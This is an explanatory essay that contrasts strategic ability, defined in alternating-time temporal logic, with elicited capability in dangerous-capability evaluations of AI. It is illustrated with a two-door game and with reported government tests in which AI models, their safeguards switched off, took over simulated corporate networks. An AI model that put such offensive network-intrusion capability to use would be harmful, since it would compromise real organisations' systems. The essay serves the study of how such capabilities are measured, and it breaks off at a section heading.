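# Strategic ability and elicited capability: two readings of "an AI system can do X" in dangerous-capability evaluation

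## Two meanings of "an AI system can do X"

Companies and government institutes test whether AI systems could cause serious harm. They report the results using "can" or "is capable of", as in "the model can break into a small company network". Such a sentence has two readings, and it may be true on one and false on the other.

It may be a claim of *strategic ability*, meaning that the model has a way of acting that gets it into the network no matter what the defenders and other software do or how chance events turn out. Or it may be a claim of *elicited capability*, meaning that the model reliably gets into the networks where evaluators tested it, once they had prompted and equipped it well. Computer scientists defined strategic ability precisely more than twenty years ago, in a formal language called alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). The idea of elicited capability comes from the practice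 of testing AI models and from recent philosophical work on that practice.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, reached a verdict of this kind on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided the attacker already has access to the network. The main evidence came from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where a full takeover takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, about 20 hours of human work. The model finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The evaluators had explicitly directed it to attack, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI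 said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

### What evaluators test, and why the verdict matters

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Most models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce text. A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model responds to an input. A *prompt* is the input someone gives a model, such as a question or a page of instructions. *Fine-tuning* is further training on additional data, which changes the weights.

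A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and includes the result in the next input. This repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, better scaffolds, more attempts and sometimes fine-tuning.

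Most of these terms appear in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may perform very differently in a good scaffold than in a chat window, so it helps to settle what counts as the model and what counts as its conditions. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines the model narrowly, as its architecture and weights. It treats everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that picks each next piece of text from the model's scores. This lets an evaluator hold the model fixed and vary everything around it. It also means, slightly awkwardly, that a fine-tuned model is strictly speaking a different model, because its weights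 have changed.

The *environment* is everything that affects the outcome but that the agent (here, the model in its scaffold) does not choose. For an attack on a network, it includes the layout of the machines, the people defending them, other programs and chance. Evaluators also call the simulated setting of a test an environment, but that setting is only one of the many environments a model might operate in.

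A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system could do something seriously harmful, or help someone do it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. The two can give different results, since an obedient model may do a great deal of damage for a malicious user. CSIS also warns that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

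People act on these verdicts. Many developers have published frameworks that commit them to specific precautions once a model reaches a specified level of capability, called a *capability threshold*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but governments have begun to write some of them into law and official codes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a California statute, Senate Bill 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as recent frameworks that require developers to assess and mitigate the threat of losing control of an AI system.

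In 2026, OpenAI's then-unreleased model Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own framework. OpenAI therefore scaled up its testing of safeguards and its security controls. It took these precautions without having shown that Astra had reached that level.

### The two readings, spelled out

Strategic ability: *there is a strategy for the agent such that, for every behaviour of the environment, X comes about.*

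Elicited capability: *there is an elicitation within a stated budget such that, in the tested conditions, the model reliably brings about X.*

In the strategic sense, an AI system can do X if there is a strategy that achieves X in every environment. A strategy is a complete rule that gives the agent's next move for every history of play it may meet, and the definition leaves open whether the model would ever find that rule. In the elicited sense, a system can do X if there is something evaluators can do to and around the model that gets it to actually do X, reliably, in the tested conditions. Both definitions rely on "there is", which is probably why English uses "can" for both.

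The strategic reading goes back to work on computer systems that interact with an environment they do not control. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) asks whether such a system can guarantee a result through its own choices "no matter how the environment resolves the external choices". In one example, several processors share memory. An older logic could express that the processors can cooperate so that processor *a* eventually reads and writes. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility". They wanted to express the stronger property that *a* gets access whatever the others do, which they call "adversarial possibility". Much everyday talk about what AI "can" do describes collaborative possibility, meaning that the thing would happen if everyone else cooperated.

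Harding and Sharadin propose the closest thing to a standard definition of elicited capability: a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not want to assume that a model is an agent with intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses this account in its guide to how such evaluations work. Evaluators cannot check directly whether a model is trying, so they have to rely on elicitation instead.

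A claim that a system can "reliably" do X should also state a success rate and whether it applies to a single attempt or a series of attempts. Three successes in ten is a low rate for single attempts, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts, each with a 0.3 probability of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. On a real network the attempts would hardly be independent, since a failed attack may alert the defenders. The success rate also depends on which version of the model is tested. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version under the same name) had taken over the same simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts.

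Both readings appear in a news story from December 2026. AISI had built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports AISI's conclusion that the newest models can take over a "simulated, hardened enterprise network" on their own, even where nobody knows of a way in. The article also quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, who warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise *any* hardened organisation. He added that the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI's claim was about elicited capability, and Haigh was cautioning readers who might take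 it as a claim about something close to strategic ability.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the evaluators had switched the models' safeguards off, and the network ran automated protection on its machines but had no person or AI responding to incidents. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all raise the results, and it asked people to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That is the right reading of a successful elicitation, because one working prompt and scaffold are enough to show that the capability can be elicited, and others may work better. But the results are a floor only under the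 conditions of the test, not for how the same models would do against a network with an alert security team.

"Every behaviour of the environment" also needs limits. If the environment can do anything, the owner can unplug the machines, and no attacker has the strategic ability to break into anything. A useful claim of strategic ability therefore comes with a list of what the environment can do. For a small, undefended network, the list is short because hardly anything in it reacts to the attacker. The two readings are fairly close in that case, but they diverge when something in the environment can act against the attacker.

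### The two-door game

A toy example shows the difference. An agent stands before two doors, left and right. In each round it picks one, and at the same moment a guard locks one. The agent gets through if it picked the unlocked door; otherwise it plays another round, up to three in all. Can the agent get through?

Suppose the agent is a language model that always picks left when the prompt only explains the rules. Against a guard who always locks the left door, it fails in all three rounds, however often the evaluators repeat the test. They then add an instruction to try the other door after finding one locked. Now the model picks left, finds the door locked, picks right and gets through in the second round every time. The model's weights and the guard are unchanged. On the elicited reading, the model can get through when tested against this guard, and evaluators who stopped after the first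 prompt would have underestimated it.

On the strategic reading the answer is no, for any agent, however clever. An agent that is still playing has learned only that every door it tried was locked. A rule that leaves nothing to chance therefore amounts to a fixed list of three doors to try in order, and there are eight such lists. For each list, there is a guard who happens to lock exactly those doors in that order. The guard does not need to know the agent's plan, because the strategic reading requires the agent to succeed against "every behaviour of the environment", including this one.

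The order of the two halves of the definition matters here. Strategic ability requires a single strategy that works against every guard, and no such strategy exists. For each guard who follows a fixed schedule, there is a plan that wins, which is to pick the door that guard leaves open in round one, but the agent would have to know its guard in advance to choose that plan.

Tossing a coin in each round does better than any fixed plan, and a scaffold can easily supply the tosses with a random-number generator. A guard who cannot foresee the toss locks the agent's door half the time, so the agent fails three times running with probability 1/8 and gets through with probability 7/8, whatever the guard does. For this reason, the mathematics of such games relies heavily on randomness. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024), a paper on games in which both players move at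 once, notes that strategies without randomness are "generally useless" in them, even in Rock-Paper-Scissors. An evaluator who counts 80 per cent as reliable would say that the coin-tossing model can get through, while one who requires certainty against every guard would still say that it cannot.

| How the model plays | Guard locks left, left, left | Guard locks right, right, right | Guard locks left, right, left |
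|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Fails | Through in round 1 | Through in round 2 |
| Left first, then switches after a locked door | Through in round 2 | Through in round 1 | Fails |
| Tosses a coin each round | Through with probability 7/8 | Through with probability 7/8 | Through with probability 7/8 |

In the last column, the prompt that let the model beat the first guard makes it lose to the third, whom it would have beaten by keeping its old habit. Evaluators who had tested the model only against the guard who locks left would have recorded the new prompt as a pure improvement.

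The old habit is a *propensity*, something a system tends to do unasked, and it is a poor guide to what the system could do if instructed differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may fail at a task because of a propensity, even when it has the capability to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls on evaluators to elicit and assess dangerous capabilities, and to assess propensities so they can judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm.

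## Strategic ability: a strategy that works whatever the environment does

In the two-door game, the agent might get through in any round, but it has no plan that guarantees it will. Philosophers were already arguing about the difference between what may happen and what someone is able to do in the 1970s, two decades before computer scientists developed ATL. One reply to their puzzle comes very close to ATL's definition.

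### Why ability is more than possibility

Logicians commonly explain "possibly" with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. Something is possible if it happens in at least one of them. On a similar account of "can", a woman can swim if she swims in at least one world that matches ours in the relevant facts, such as her training and the state of her muscles.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that no explanation of this kind works. In his best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* discusses, a player picks from a pack of cards lying face down. He can pick a card that is red or black, because every card is one or the other, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one.

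If "can" meant "does so in at least one relevant world", there would be a relevant world in which the player picks a card that is red or black. If that card is red, it would follow that he can pick out a red card, and if it is black, that he can pick out a black one. Either way, the explanation would imply that he has an ability he lacks. This holds whichever worlds count as relevant.

Kenny also denied that doing something once proves that one can do it. *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges* (Mandelkern 2024) quotes his examples. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. Pope Pius XII gave speeches in English that he had learned by heart, though he could not really speak the language. Kenny guessed at the spelling of "seize" and got it right half the time. He allowed an exception for tasks so hard that luck cannot explain success, such as pushing one's wife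 in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. By the same reasoning, even a few complete runs of a 32-step attack on a simulated network are considerable evidence of ability, because an AI system is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck.

The philosopher Mark Brown accepted the card example but thought he could explain it using possible worlds. In *On the logic of ability* (1988), he replaced the single world with a cluster of worlds, which represents the ways one action might turn out. On his account, someone can bring about A if A is true at every world in some relevant cluster. Saying "I can" then means that there is "an action open to me, the execution of which would assure" the result (Brown, quoted in *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework*, 2012), even if the action doesn't settle every other detail.

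In the card example, the cluster for drawing the top card contains some worlds where the card is red and some where it is black. The card is red or black in all of these worlds, so the player can draw a red or black card. It is red in only some of them, and the same is true for every other card he might draw, so he cannot draw a red card. Brown's condition puts "there is" before "every", as the definition of strategic ability does.

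Brown's account has problems when applied to the English word "can". In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) discuss a speaker who says she cannot but eat another cookie. On Brown's account, this means that no action of hers is sure to avoid the cookie, so she might still avoid it by luck. But she means that she is going to eat it. Mandelkern and his co-authors propose that an ability requires a "practically available" action, and that availability depends partly on whether the agent knows the action is a way to get the result.

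An example in Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility* shows why knowledge might matter. Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. Schwarz distinguishes a weaker reading of "can", on which accidental success counts, from a stronger one, on which it does not.

Brown's condition can still be adopted as the definition of a technical term, but by that definition Maisy can open the safe even though she has no idea which digits to enter. Entering the right digits is one of the things she could do, and it is sure to open the safe.

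### Concurrent game structures

Brown's condition covers a single action. Breaking into a network takes many, and other people act in between. To handle such cases Alur and colleagues define a *concurrent game structure*, which is a full description of who can do what and what happens as a result. It consists of:

- a finite number of players, one or more of whom may stand for the environment;
- a finite set of states;
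- a list of basic facts, such as "the file is copied", with a record of which facts hold in which state;
- for each player in each state, a list of at least one available move;
- a transition function, which takes a state and one move from every player and gives the next state.

All players move at the same time. We can still describe a game in which they take turns by giving each player only one available move when it is not their turn.

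Nothing in the structure is random: the state and the moves together fix what comes next. Anything the agent cannot be sure of therefore has to enter the game as some other player's move. An unreliable server becomes a player who may crash at the worst possible moment. (Later versions of the logic add probabilities.)

As before, a strategy gives a player's next move for every history of play. Here, a history is the finite sequence of states so far. Suppose each member of a group of players A, which may have just one member, has a strategy. The *outcome set* from a state q contains every infinite sequence of states that starts at q and can arise when the members of A follow their strategies and the other players make any moves available to them.

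The formulas of ATL put a group in double angle brackets, followed by a claim about time:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next φ is true at q if the members of A have strategies such that φ holds in the state right after q in every sequence in the outcome set.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always φ is true at q if they have strategies such that φ holds in every state of every such sequence.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ until ψ) is true at q if they have strategies such that every such sequence reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in every state before that.

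"Eventually ψ" is "until" with no condition on the earlier states. The formula ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ eventually *copied* means the attacker has a strategy that gets the file copied whatever anyone else does. ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ (*undetected* until *copied*) is a stronger claim, because the strategy must also keep the attacker hidden until the file is copied.

The formula with "next" is Brown's condition in another notation. It is true when the group has a combination of moves for which φ holds in every state that could follow it. Those states correspond to Brown's cluster.

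Formulas can also contain other formulas, which makes it possible to express who holds a decision. Alur and colleagues describe a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a railway crossing. One of their formulas means that a train outside the crossing can make a request, after which the controller can make sure that permission comes and can also make sure that it never does.

### Collaborative and adversarial possibility

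The group in the brackets can include all, some or none of the players. If it includes all of them, ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ eventually φ means only that some course of events leads to φ. If it is empty, the formula means that every course of events leads to φ. An older logic, CTL (computation tree logic), can express only these two cases.

The processors with the shared memory belonged to a computer called the Gigamax. The requirement was to rule out deadlock, a state in which some processor *a* can never again access a memory cell. In CTL, the requirement expresses only collaborative possibility, so it holds even if *a* can read only when processor *b* yields and *b* never does. Alur and colleagues make it express adversarial possibility by putting ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in front of "eventually *read*" and "eventually *write*".

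Strategic ability and collaborative possibility also differ when a system grows. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component has a strategy to reach φ when analysed on its own, it also has one in any larger system that includes it. The strategy already works against everything the surroundings might do, and adding another component only restricts them to some of those behaviours. Collaborative possibility, however, can be lost, because the added component may not cooperate.

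The same holds for tests of AI systems. Suppose a model breaks into a test network because the other software there happens to behave in ways that help it. Adding one monitoring program may stop it. If the model had a strategy that worked against everything monitoring programs can do, it would still succeed after one was added, as long as the list of things they can do was complete.

### How to compute who can force what

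*Model checking* is the automatic procedure that takes a game and a formula and finds the states in which the formula is true. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually φ it works backwards from the goal:

1. Start with the set of states in which φ already holds.
2. Find every state outside the set from which the members of A have a combination of moves that leads into the set, whatever moves the other players make.
3. Add these states and repeat step 2 with the larger set. Stop when there is nothing to add.

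The game has finitely many states, so the procedure must stop. The final set contains exactly the states from which A can force φ. A state added in the first pass is one step from the goal, a state added in the second pass is at most two steps away, and so on. The procedure also gives A a strategy, which is to make, in each state, the moves that got that state into the set. This strategy requires no memory of earlier states.

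If a state is never added to the set, then whatever the members of A do there, the others have some combination of moves that leads to another state outside the set. The same is true in that state, so for every strategy of A, there is a course of events that never reaches the goal.

For "always", the procedure starts with all the states where φ holds and removes those from which A cannot guarantee that the next state is also in the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

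The two-door game, without its limit of three rounds, is a small example with only two states, *start* and *through*. In *start*, the agent picks the left or right door while the guard locks one of them. If the agent picks the locked door, the game stays in *start*. Otherwise it moves to *through* and remains there. The question is whether ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ eventually *through* is true in *start*.

The initial set contains only *through*. The agent cannot force its way there from *start*, because the guard may have locked whichever door the agent picks, and then the game stays where it is. The first pass therefore adds nothing, the procedure stops, and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ eventually *through* is false in *start*. An agent that tosses a coin each round would eventually get through with probability 1, but an endless run of bad luck is still possible, and ATL in its original form has no way to discount it. ⟨⟨agent,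 guard⟩⟩ eventually *through* is true in *start*, because together the two can arrange for the agent to pick the open door.

Now the agent sees which door is locked before it chooses. The game needs two more states, *left locked* and *right locked*. In *start*, the guard locks a door while the agent waits. The agent then picks a door, and if it picks the locked one, the game goes back to *start*.

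The initial set is again just *through*. In *left locked* the agent can pick right and get through, and in *right locked* it can pick left, so the first pass adds both. In *start* the guard can move only to *left locked* or *right locked*, both now in the set, so the second pass adds *start*. The answer is yes, and the strategy is to pick whichever door is open.

Two further versions show that the answer depends on the details of the game. If the agent has to pick first and the guard sees its choice before locking a door, the guard can always lock the door the agent picked, so the answer is no. In the other version, both again move at once, but the guard cannot lock the same door twice in a row. Now the agent can pick left every time. If the left door is locked in the first round, the guard has to lock the right door in the second, which leaves the left one open.

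| Version of the game | First pass adds | Second pass adds | Can the agent force its way through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | Nothing | | No |
| Agent sees the locked door, then picks | *Left locked* and *right locked* | *Start* | Yes |
| Guard sees the agent's pick, then locks | Nothing | | No |
| Both move at once, never the same lock twice running | The states after a failed round | *Start* | Yes |

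The agent has the same two doors in every row, but the answer depends on what the guard may do and when he has to do it.

### What the verdict takes for granted

A record of past games may not show which version is being played. Alur and colleagues demonstrate this with a process that sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y. The environment can guarantee that the two stay equal if it sees the new value of x before choosing y, but not if it has to choose without seeing it. Both games allow exactly the same sequences of states, so someone who saw only the sequence of states could not tell whether the environment was reacting to the process or had matched it by chance.

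Whether a strategy exists can also depend on assumptions about the long run. The controller at the railway crossing may grant the train's request, refuse it or put off the decision. The train has no strategy that guarantees it entry, since the controller may go on refusing for ever. Alur and colleagues add a *fairness constraint*, which rules out some infinite sequences of events as unrealistic. If a controller that receives requests again and again must also grant them again and again, the train can guarantee entry by continuing to request it.

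The train loses the ability again if the constraint is slightly weaker and the controller only has to grant a request that stays pending without interruption. He can then refuse each request promptly, which ends it, and wait for the next. The train and the controller have the same moves available in all these cases.

According to Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, an advantage of formal description is that it makes people notice their implicit assumptions, which they can then accept, reject or relax. A claim that an AI system can break into a network involves many such assumptions: whether the defenders see a command before it takes effect or only afterwards, whether they can disconnect a machine and how often they can reasonably do so, and whether they must leave some service open to the outside because the business depends on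 it. A two-line claim about what a model "can" do leaves these assumptions unstated, but anyone running the procedure above must specify them.

### How long the computation takes

For ATL, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula. The size is the number of transitions, with one for each combination of moves in each state. The two-door game with simultaneous moves has five transitions, four from *start* and one from *through*.

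ATL\* is a richer version of the logic, in which a single pair of brackets can govern a combination of claims about time. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a player has a strategy to ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. Model checking takes much longer for ATL\* than for ATL. It is *2EXPTIME-complete*, which means that in the worst case the time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the problem. Long formulas are the cause, because the algorithm has to translate the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that tracks how far the play has got towards satisfying it, and this automaton can be enormous. For formulas of limited length, the time is polynomial in the size of the game.

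Even for plain ATL, an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the size of the game can be slow, because realistic games can have so many states. Engineers describe a system by its variables rather than listing its states, and n variables with two values each give up to 2ⁿ states. Forty yes-or-no facts about a network, such as whether a given port is open or a given password has leaked, can give more than a trillion. An algorithm that is linear in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the engineers' description. Working directly from that description does not solve the problem in general. Alur and colleagues note that even a single backward step may then require the resources of PSPACE or NEXPTIME, complexity classes that contain far harder problems than any linear-time algorithm can handle.

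### Tools in 2025 and 2026

ATL model checkers have existed since the late 1990s. Many save space by storing a set of states as a compressed logical formula instead of a list, which works well when the states have a regular pattern.

The first program built specifically for full ATL\* came out in October 2025. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) tested it in *ATL\*AS* on a family of artificial games about counters. When the program stored states as lists, a game of nearly 500,000 states took more than 27 hours. Storing them as compressed sets let it handle over 3 million states in less than an hour and a half on an ordinary desktop processor. Long formulas remained a problem, as the theory predicts. In a series of increasingly long formulas on a game of about 1,000 states, running times grew exponentially from the twelfth formula, and every available translator ran out of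 resources from the nineteenth on.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled a cyberattack. One attacker moves among five servers, scanning them for weaknesses, exploiting what it finds and raising its privileges. Two automated defenders can inspect a server, remove intruders or restore the machine from a clean copy. Each of these actions uses part of a shared budget. They asked how large the budget must be for the defenders to have a strategy that leaves the target server uncompromised at the end of ten steps, whatever the attacker does. The program needed less than an hour for games like this one, with more than a million states.

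The smallest sufficient budget was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on how the defenders judged what they saw. Real defenders do not see everything an attacker does, but no algorithm can solve the general problem once limited observation is added to this logic. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli therefore approximated limited observation with four hand-written rules. Each rule turns the traces on a server into a level of suspicion, which determines the countermeasures a defender may take. At a budget of 12, the defenders can protect the server under two of the rules but not under the other two. The guarantee is rigorous, but it holds only under the rule chosen to represent how defenders judge what they see.

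Researchers have begun to use language models to help search for strategies. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) work with a variant of ATL that admits only simple strategies, which are short lists of rules such as "if the alarm is on, wait; otherwise, scan". The total length of the conditions in a list is limited, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with that limit, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Aruta and colleagues instead had an open-weight language model, Qwen3-32B, propose a strategy, which a conventional model checker then tested. If the checker rejected the strategy, the language model could receive feedback and try again.

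The combination of language model and checker gave the right result on 92 per cent of 1,411 test games. The errors were 41 strategies that failed the check and 72 games for which the model produced no valid strategy although one seemed to exist. Some of those 72 may not be errors, because the comparison established only that a strategy of unlimited complexity existed. The largest games had 50 states and a team of 11 agents and took about 200 seconds, whereas an existing tool ran out of time at 14 states and a team of three. The method accepts a strategy only after the checker has certified it, so a bad guess by the language model can cause the method to miss an ability but cannot produce a false claim of one.

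Language models can also write the formula. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, collected 1,100 English requirements with expert translations into ATL or ATL\*. Their best small model, trained on such examples, reached an accuracy of 0.84, and the strongest commercial model reached 0.86 after seeing only a few examples. At these rates about one formula in six or seven is wrong, and a checker will still return a definite verdict on it.

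Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in English. "Every agent can prevent a breach" may mean that each agent has a strategy to prevent one on its own, or that the agents have a strategy if they all work together. In a company with two security teams, only the first reading implies that either team could keep the network safe without the other.

### What stands between these tools and a real AI agent

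All these results are about games that people built by hand. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues deliberately kept theirs small enough to fit into a language model's input. A language model at a command line writes text rather than choosing from a menu of "scan", "exploit" and "escalate". With 100,000 tokens to choose from (the fragments of words in which it reads and writes), there are 10⁵⁰ possible commands of ten tokens. To keep the game manageable, its builder has to group nearly all of these into a few moves and decide in advance what each move achieves.

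Those decisions can make the verdict wrong in either direction. Giving the attacker a move it does not have, or leaving out something the defenders can do, may credit the attacker with an ability it lacks. Leaving out an attacker's move may hide a real ability, and the moves that people leave out are likely to be the ones they do not know about. AISI's Zero Energy network had no deliberately planted way in, but OpenAI's models still took it over. A game that listed only the attacks its designers knew of might well have had no winning strategy for the attacker, in which case the model checker would have analysed the game correctly but given the wrong verdict about the network.

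Even a perfect description of the network would leave out the AI system. Whether ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ eventually *copied* is true depends on the moves open to the attacker, not on who plays that role. A leading AI model, a teenager and a program that types random characters all get the same verdict if they have the same moves available. To get a verdict on a particular model, we would have to write its behaviour into the game as a fixed rule and then check whether the file gets copied in every course of events that remains. That rule is spread over billions of weights, and the only practical way to find out what the model does in a given situation is to run it.

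Strategies in ATL may also depend on the complete state of the game. In the scenario with the five servers, this includes the defenders' remaining budget and how suspicious they are of each machine. If the checker finds that the attacker can take over a server, the winning strategy may rely on watching the budget and attacking once it runs out, which a real attacker could hardly do without seeing the defenders' accounts.

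## Strategic ability when the agent cannot see or remember everything

In basic ATL, a strategy may depend on facts the agent cannot see, such as the defenders' remaining budget. An agent can therefore have a strategic ability by ATL's definition but never be able to use it. The usual remedy is to count only strategies the agent could follow based on what it observes.

### A door locked out of sight

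In a variant of the two-door game, the guard locks one door before the agent arrives. The lock then stays where it is, the doors look the same, and the agent gets one try.

Basic ATL does not distinguish this game from one in which the agent can see the lock. The agent wins from *left locked* by picking right and from *right locked* by picking left, so "pick whichever door is open" counts as a strategy, and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ eventually *through* is true before the guard has locked anything.

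Jamroga discusses a similar example, which he calls Schobbens' robber. Every morning a guard sets a new one-digit code, 0 or 1, on a bank vault. Later a robber has to enter the code without knowing it, and a wrong digit sets off the alarm. In basic ATL, "the robber can open the vault" is true. Adding a knowledge operator does not solve the problem, because "the robber knows that he can open the vault" is also true. Before the guard sets the code, the robber knows what state the game is in, and a winning strategy exists in that state.

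Most proposed solutions admit only *uniform strategies*, which prescribe the same move in situations the agent cannot tell apart. Write q ~ q′ if the agent cannot tell state q from state q′. A strategy s that uses no memory is uniform if

q ~ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′).

For strategies with memory, the same condition applies to histories. Two histories look the same to the agent if they are equally long and their states look the same to it at every step.

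When the agent cannot see the lock, it cannot tell the two states apart (*left locked* ~ *right locked*). With one try, it has two uniform strategies, "pick left" and "pick right", and each fails in one of the states. Each state has a winning move, but no uniform strategy wins in both.

With two tries, the strategy "left, then right" is uniform because it prescribes the same moves wherever the lock is. It always wins if the lock stays on the same door. A guard who could move the lock between tries might defeat it by locking the left door first and then the right.

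Strategic ability also depends on memory. If the doors look the same after a failed try and the agent has forgotten that try, a uniform strategy must prescribe the same door again. Jamroga gives the example of a man at a shooting gallery who knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells, but not which one. He can shoot left, shoot right or look inside. If he can remember what he saw, he can look and then shoot. If he is too tired to remember anything, a uniform strategy that has him look first will have him look again every time, so he never shoots.

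A language model's memory during a task is largely what the scaffold puts back into its input. If the scaffold drops the log of failed attempts, the system could lose an ability even though the model and the network stay the same.

### Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

Suppose the guard has already locked the left door and the agent has one try. "Pick right" is a uniform strategy, and it will in fact get the agent through. Someone who can see the lock might say that the agent can get through, much as Maisy can open a safe whose combination she does not know. Jamroga separates three claims here:

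- There is a uniform strategy that wins from the actual state.
- The agent knows that there is such a strategy.
- There is a uniform strategy that the agent knows will win.

Each claim follows from the one below it but does not imply it. When the agent cannot see which door is locked, it knows that one of the two choices will work but not which one, so only the last claim is false. If the guard sometimes locks both doors, the agent cannot know that a winning choice exists, though one does exist on days when he locks only the left door. If the agent gets two tries and only one door is locked, all three claims are true.

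K stands for "the agent knows" and ∃σ for "there is a strategy σ". K ∃σ (σ wins) means that the agent knows some strategy wins, while ∃σ K (σ wins) means that there is a particular strategy the agent knows wins. Similarly, a detective may know that one of the guests is the murderer without knowing which one.

Naumov and Yuan (2019), in *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, give an example based on the Battle of the Atlantic. An Allied convoy and a German submarine each choose one of three routes. Mines block one route, but neither side knows which. The British have broken the German code and learn that the submarine will take route 2. At least one of the other two routes is free of mines, so the British have a strategy that saves the convoy and know that they have one, but they do not know which route to choose. Naumov and Yuan credit a side with the power to bring something about only if it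 has a strategy, knows that it has one and knows what it is.

Other logicians treat this strongest claim as a definition of *knowing how*. Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, add an operator Kh to the logic of knowledge. Let M be a description of the possible states and actions, and let [s] be the set of states that the agent cannot tell apart from s. A strategy takes the agent from one such set to another. The truth condition is:

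M, s ⊨ Kh φ if and only if there is a uniform strategy σ such that every complete run of σ from [s] is finite and ends in a set [t] throughout which φ is true.

In their example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Without the allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With it, pills may fail, but surgery will work. If the doctor can test for the allergy, she knows how to cure the pain. She runs the test, then operates if the result is positive and gives pills if it is negative. If no test is available, she knows that some treatment would work but does not know how to cure the pain.

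Testing first is legitimate because know-how can be built in stages. In this logic, an agent that knows how to reach a point where it will know how to achieve φ already knows how to achieve φ. If Maisy knows how to look up the combination, she knows how to open the safe. But knowing how to achieve each of two goals does not imply knowing how to achieve both together. Fervari and colleagues mention that someone may know how to get drunk and know how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk. Similarly, an attacker may know how to copy a file and how to stay undetected, but not how to copy the file undetected.

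Sometimes one party knows the strategy and another has to carry it out. In one of Jamroga's examples, a team has to enter the digits of a code from separate locations, and each member has only partial information about the code. A few members who pool their information can work out the whole code, but they still need the others to enter it. Jamroga also allows for a "consulting company", an outside group that identifies the right strategy for the team. An AI model that advises a novice could do the same, which is one reason dangerous-capability evaluations also test whether a model can help someone else do harm.

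In all these logics, an agent knows whatever is true in every state compatible with its observations, however much computing it would take to work that out. In public-key encryption, for example, the public key mathematically determines the private one. An attacker who has seen the public key would therefore count as knowing the private key and how to decrypt the messages, even though the system is designed so that nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one.

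The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already allowed for this difference in 1969. Jamroga recounts that they suggested three possible meanings for "the program can achieve φ". It could mean that there is a subprogram that would achieve φ if it were running, that the program has enough information to prove that this subprogram works, or that the program's own problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram if φ became one of its goals. Jamroga notes that the logics in his book cannot express the third meaning because they include no problem-solving procedure. This third meaning is the closest to elicited capability, which concerns what a model would actually come up with.

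### What partial information does to the computation

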